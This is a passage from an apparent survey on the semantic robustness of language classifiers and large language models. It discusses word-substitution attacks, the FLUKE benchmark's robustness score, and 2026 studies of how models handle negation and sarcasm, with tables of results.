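where *d* is the distance between the model's internal vectors for two texts. The penalty disappears once the antonym version is farther from the original than the synonym version by at least the margin *m*. This reduced both kinds of error compared with normal training, but gave up more than half of SAFER's improvement against synonyms. Nobody checked that each antonym changed the correct label, so some of the successful antonym attacks are not real errors. For example, whether the weather is "great" or "bad" makes no difference to whether "we should go out and have fun" implies some outdoor activity.

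Robustness to substitution still matters. If all the texts in a perturbation set have the same correct label, a classifier that gets every one right must give them all the same answer. Robustness on such a set is therefore necessary for classifying its texts correctly, but not sufficient for classifying any others correctly. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska complain that the field has spent too long on trivial manipulation of symbols. That may be a fair criticism if the goal is a theory of language understanding, but an attacker has no reason to avoid a trivial change that works. The trade-off in SAFER's results is a better reason for concern, because it suggests that careless training for robustness to substitution can make a classifier worse in other ways.

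### Later tests with rules

*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) lists certification beyond norm-based balls as an open problem. Most later work on linguistic rules has measured performance rather than proving robustness.

In *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023) combine average and worst-case measures to test whether a model's word vectors still reveal the grammar of a sentence after a few words have changed. For each sentence, they sample several altered versions and record the largest drop in performance, then average these drops over all sentences. This prevents many harmless versions from masking a very damaging one, although sampling may miss the true worst case. BERT's vectors were as brittle as those of Word2Vec, an older embedding with one fixed vector per word. The substitutions are meant to preserve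 grammar but often lose the meaning, as when one turned a windpipe cell into a "trachea cubicle".

*FLUKE*, a test suite by Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), is closer to the original idea of semantic robustness. GPT-4o makes small changes to existing test items, including five kinds of negation, from "not afraid" to "seldom afraid" and "fearless". For the classification tasks, four people per item then checked the wording and chose the correct label without seeing the old one. A model counts as robust on an item if it is right both before and after the change, or wrong both times. The score is

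*U* = (100/*N*) × Σ |*m*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ|,

where *o*ᵢ is 1 if the model got the original item *i* right and 0 otherwise, *m*ᵢ is the same for the changed item, and *N* is the number of items. Unlike La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's average, *U* also counts wrong answers that become right. If ten of 100 items go from right to wrong and ten others from wrong to right, accuracy is unchanged and the model is semantically robust with τ = 0, but *U* is 20.

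The table compares negation with replacing words by synonyms, broader or narrower terms, idioms or invented words. Lower scores are better.

| Task | GPT-5, negation | GPT-5, word replacement | DeepSeek R1, negation | DeepSeek R1, word replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 22.4 | 10.0 | 30.6 | 10.0 |
| School mathematics problems | 7.0 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Following precise instructions | 23.0 | 7.1 | 23.0 | 7.1 |
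| Finding names in text | 10.5 | 8.5 | 15.2 | 9.4 |

With about 100 items per test, a score near 22 has a standard error of about four points, so small differences between models mean little. But negation was harder than word replacement in every row, usually by a wide margin, so word-replacement scores would be a poor substitute for testing negation. Increasing model size also helped less with negation. On the mathematics problems, going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters lowered Llama 3.1's score from 12 to 5 for word replacement, but only from 22 to 18 for negation. On sentiment analysis, Otmakhova and colleagues found large language models more robust overall than BERT, GPT-2 and T5.

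### Negation and sarcasm in the language models of 2026

Newer models still make mistakes with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted a "not" into questions that a model had answered correctly, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" The model then had to name something other than Madrid. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. Across all eight models, the rate ranged from 37% to 71%. Some of these repeats may be charitable readings, since a person might also take such an odd question for a typing error.

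However, the open models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it, which suggests that the explanation is more complicated. Yoon and colleagues traced this to how the models handle "not". The models weaken the retrieval of the original answer and strengthen a favoured alternative, such as Paris, but they still give the original answer if its support is strong enough. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a partly different mechanism in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. These models sometimes suppress the negated idea, but more often they build a representation of the whole phrase, so that "not gas" favours liquids and solids. They still often answer wrongly because attention in the late layers promotes simple shortcuts. Switching off the parts responsible greatly improved accuracy.

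The form of a negation matters as well as its presence. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy differs greatly depending on whether the same negation appears as a prefix or as the word "not". Replacing "not likely" with "unlikely" preserves the meaning but changes the number of words, so a set of single-word substitutions can't include it.

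Training can improve how models handle negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trains text embeddings on examples of negation and hedging written by a language model, and reports large gains on negation tests without a loss of general ability. Applying the same examples to a language model also improved its handling of negation, but slightly reduced its performance in mathematics.

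Recent models detect sarcasm fairly well when asked to look for it. In *Emo-Jev*, Zhang and Yu (2026) asked five models which texts in two collections were ironic or sarcastic, without giving them any examples. The table gives macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a score for each label, then averages the scores so that a rare label counts as much as a common one.

| Model | SemEval-2018, direct answer | SemEval-2018, reasoning first | iSarcasmEval, direct answer | iSarcasmEval, reasoning first |
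|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 87.0 | 86.9 | 70.3 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.6 | 86.3 | 75.4 | 77.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 83.3 | 77.9 | 64.6 | 59.8 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-mini | 83.0 | 85.6 | 70.2 | 71.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 79.0 | 79.4 | 65.3 | 65.8 |

Every model did worse on the second collection. Reasoning before answering helped some models but hurt DeepSeek. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, concludes that scale alone does not guarantee that a model understands sarcasm, especially when the sarcasm depends on culture or context. It also describes a benchmark on which performance dropped for varieties of English from outside the traditionally English-speaking countries, with the largest drop on sarcasm.

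Detecting sarcasm on request is easier in one respect than the task La Malfa and Kwiatkowska have in mind, because the prompt specifies what to look for. A sentiment classifier has to recognize without such a prompt that "thank me later" is not gratitude. To measure semantic robustness to sarcasm, one would ask these models only whether each review is positive or negative, and compare their accuracy on sarcastic and plain reviews.
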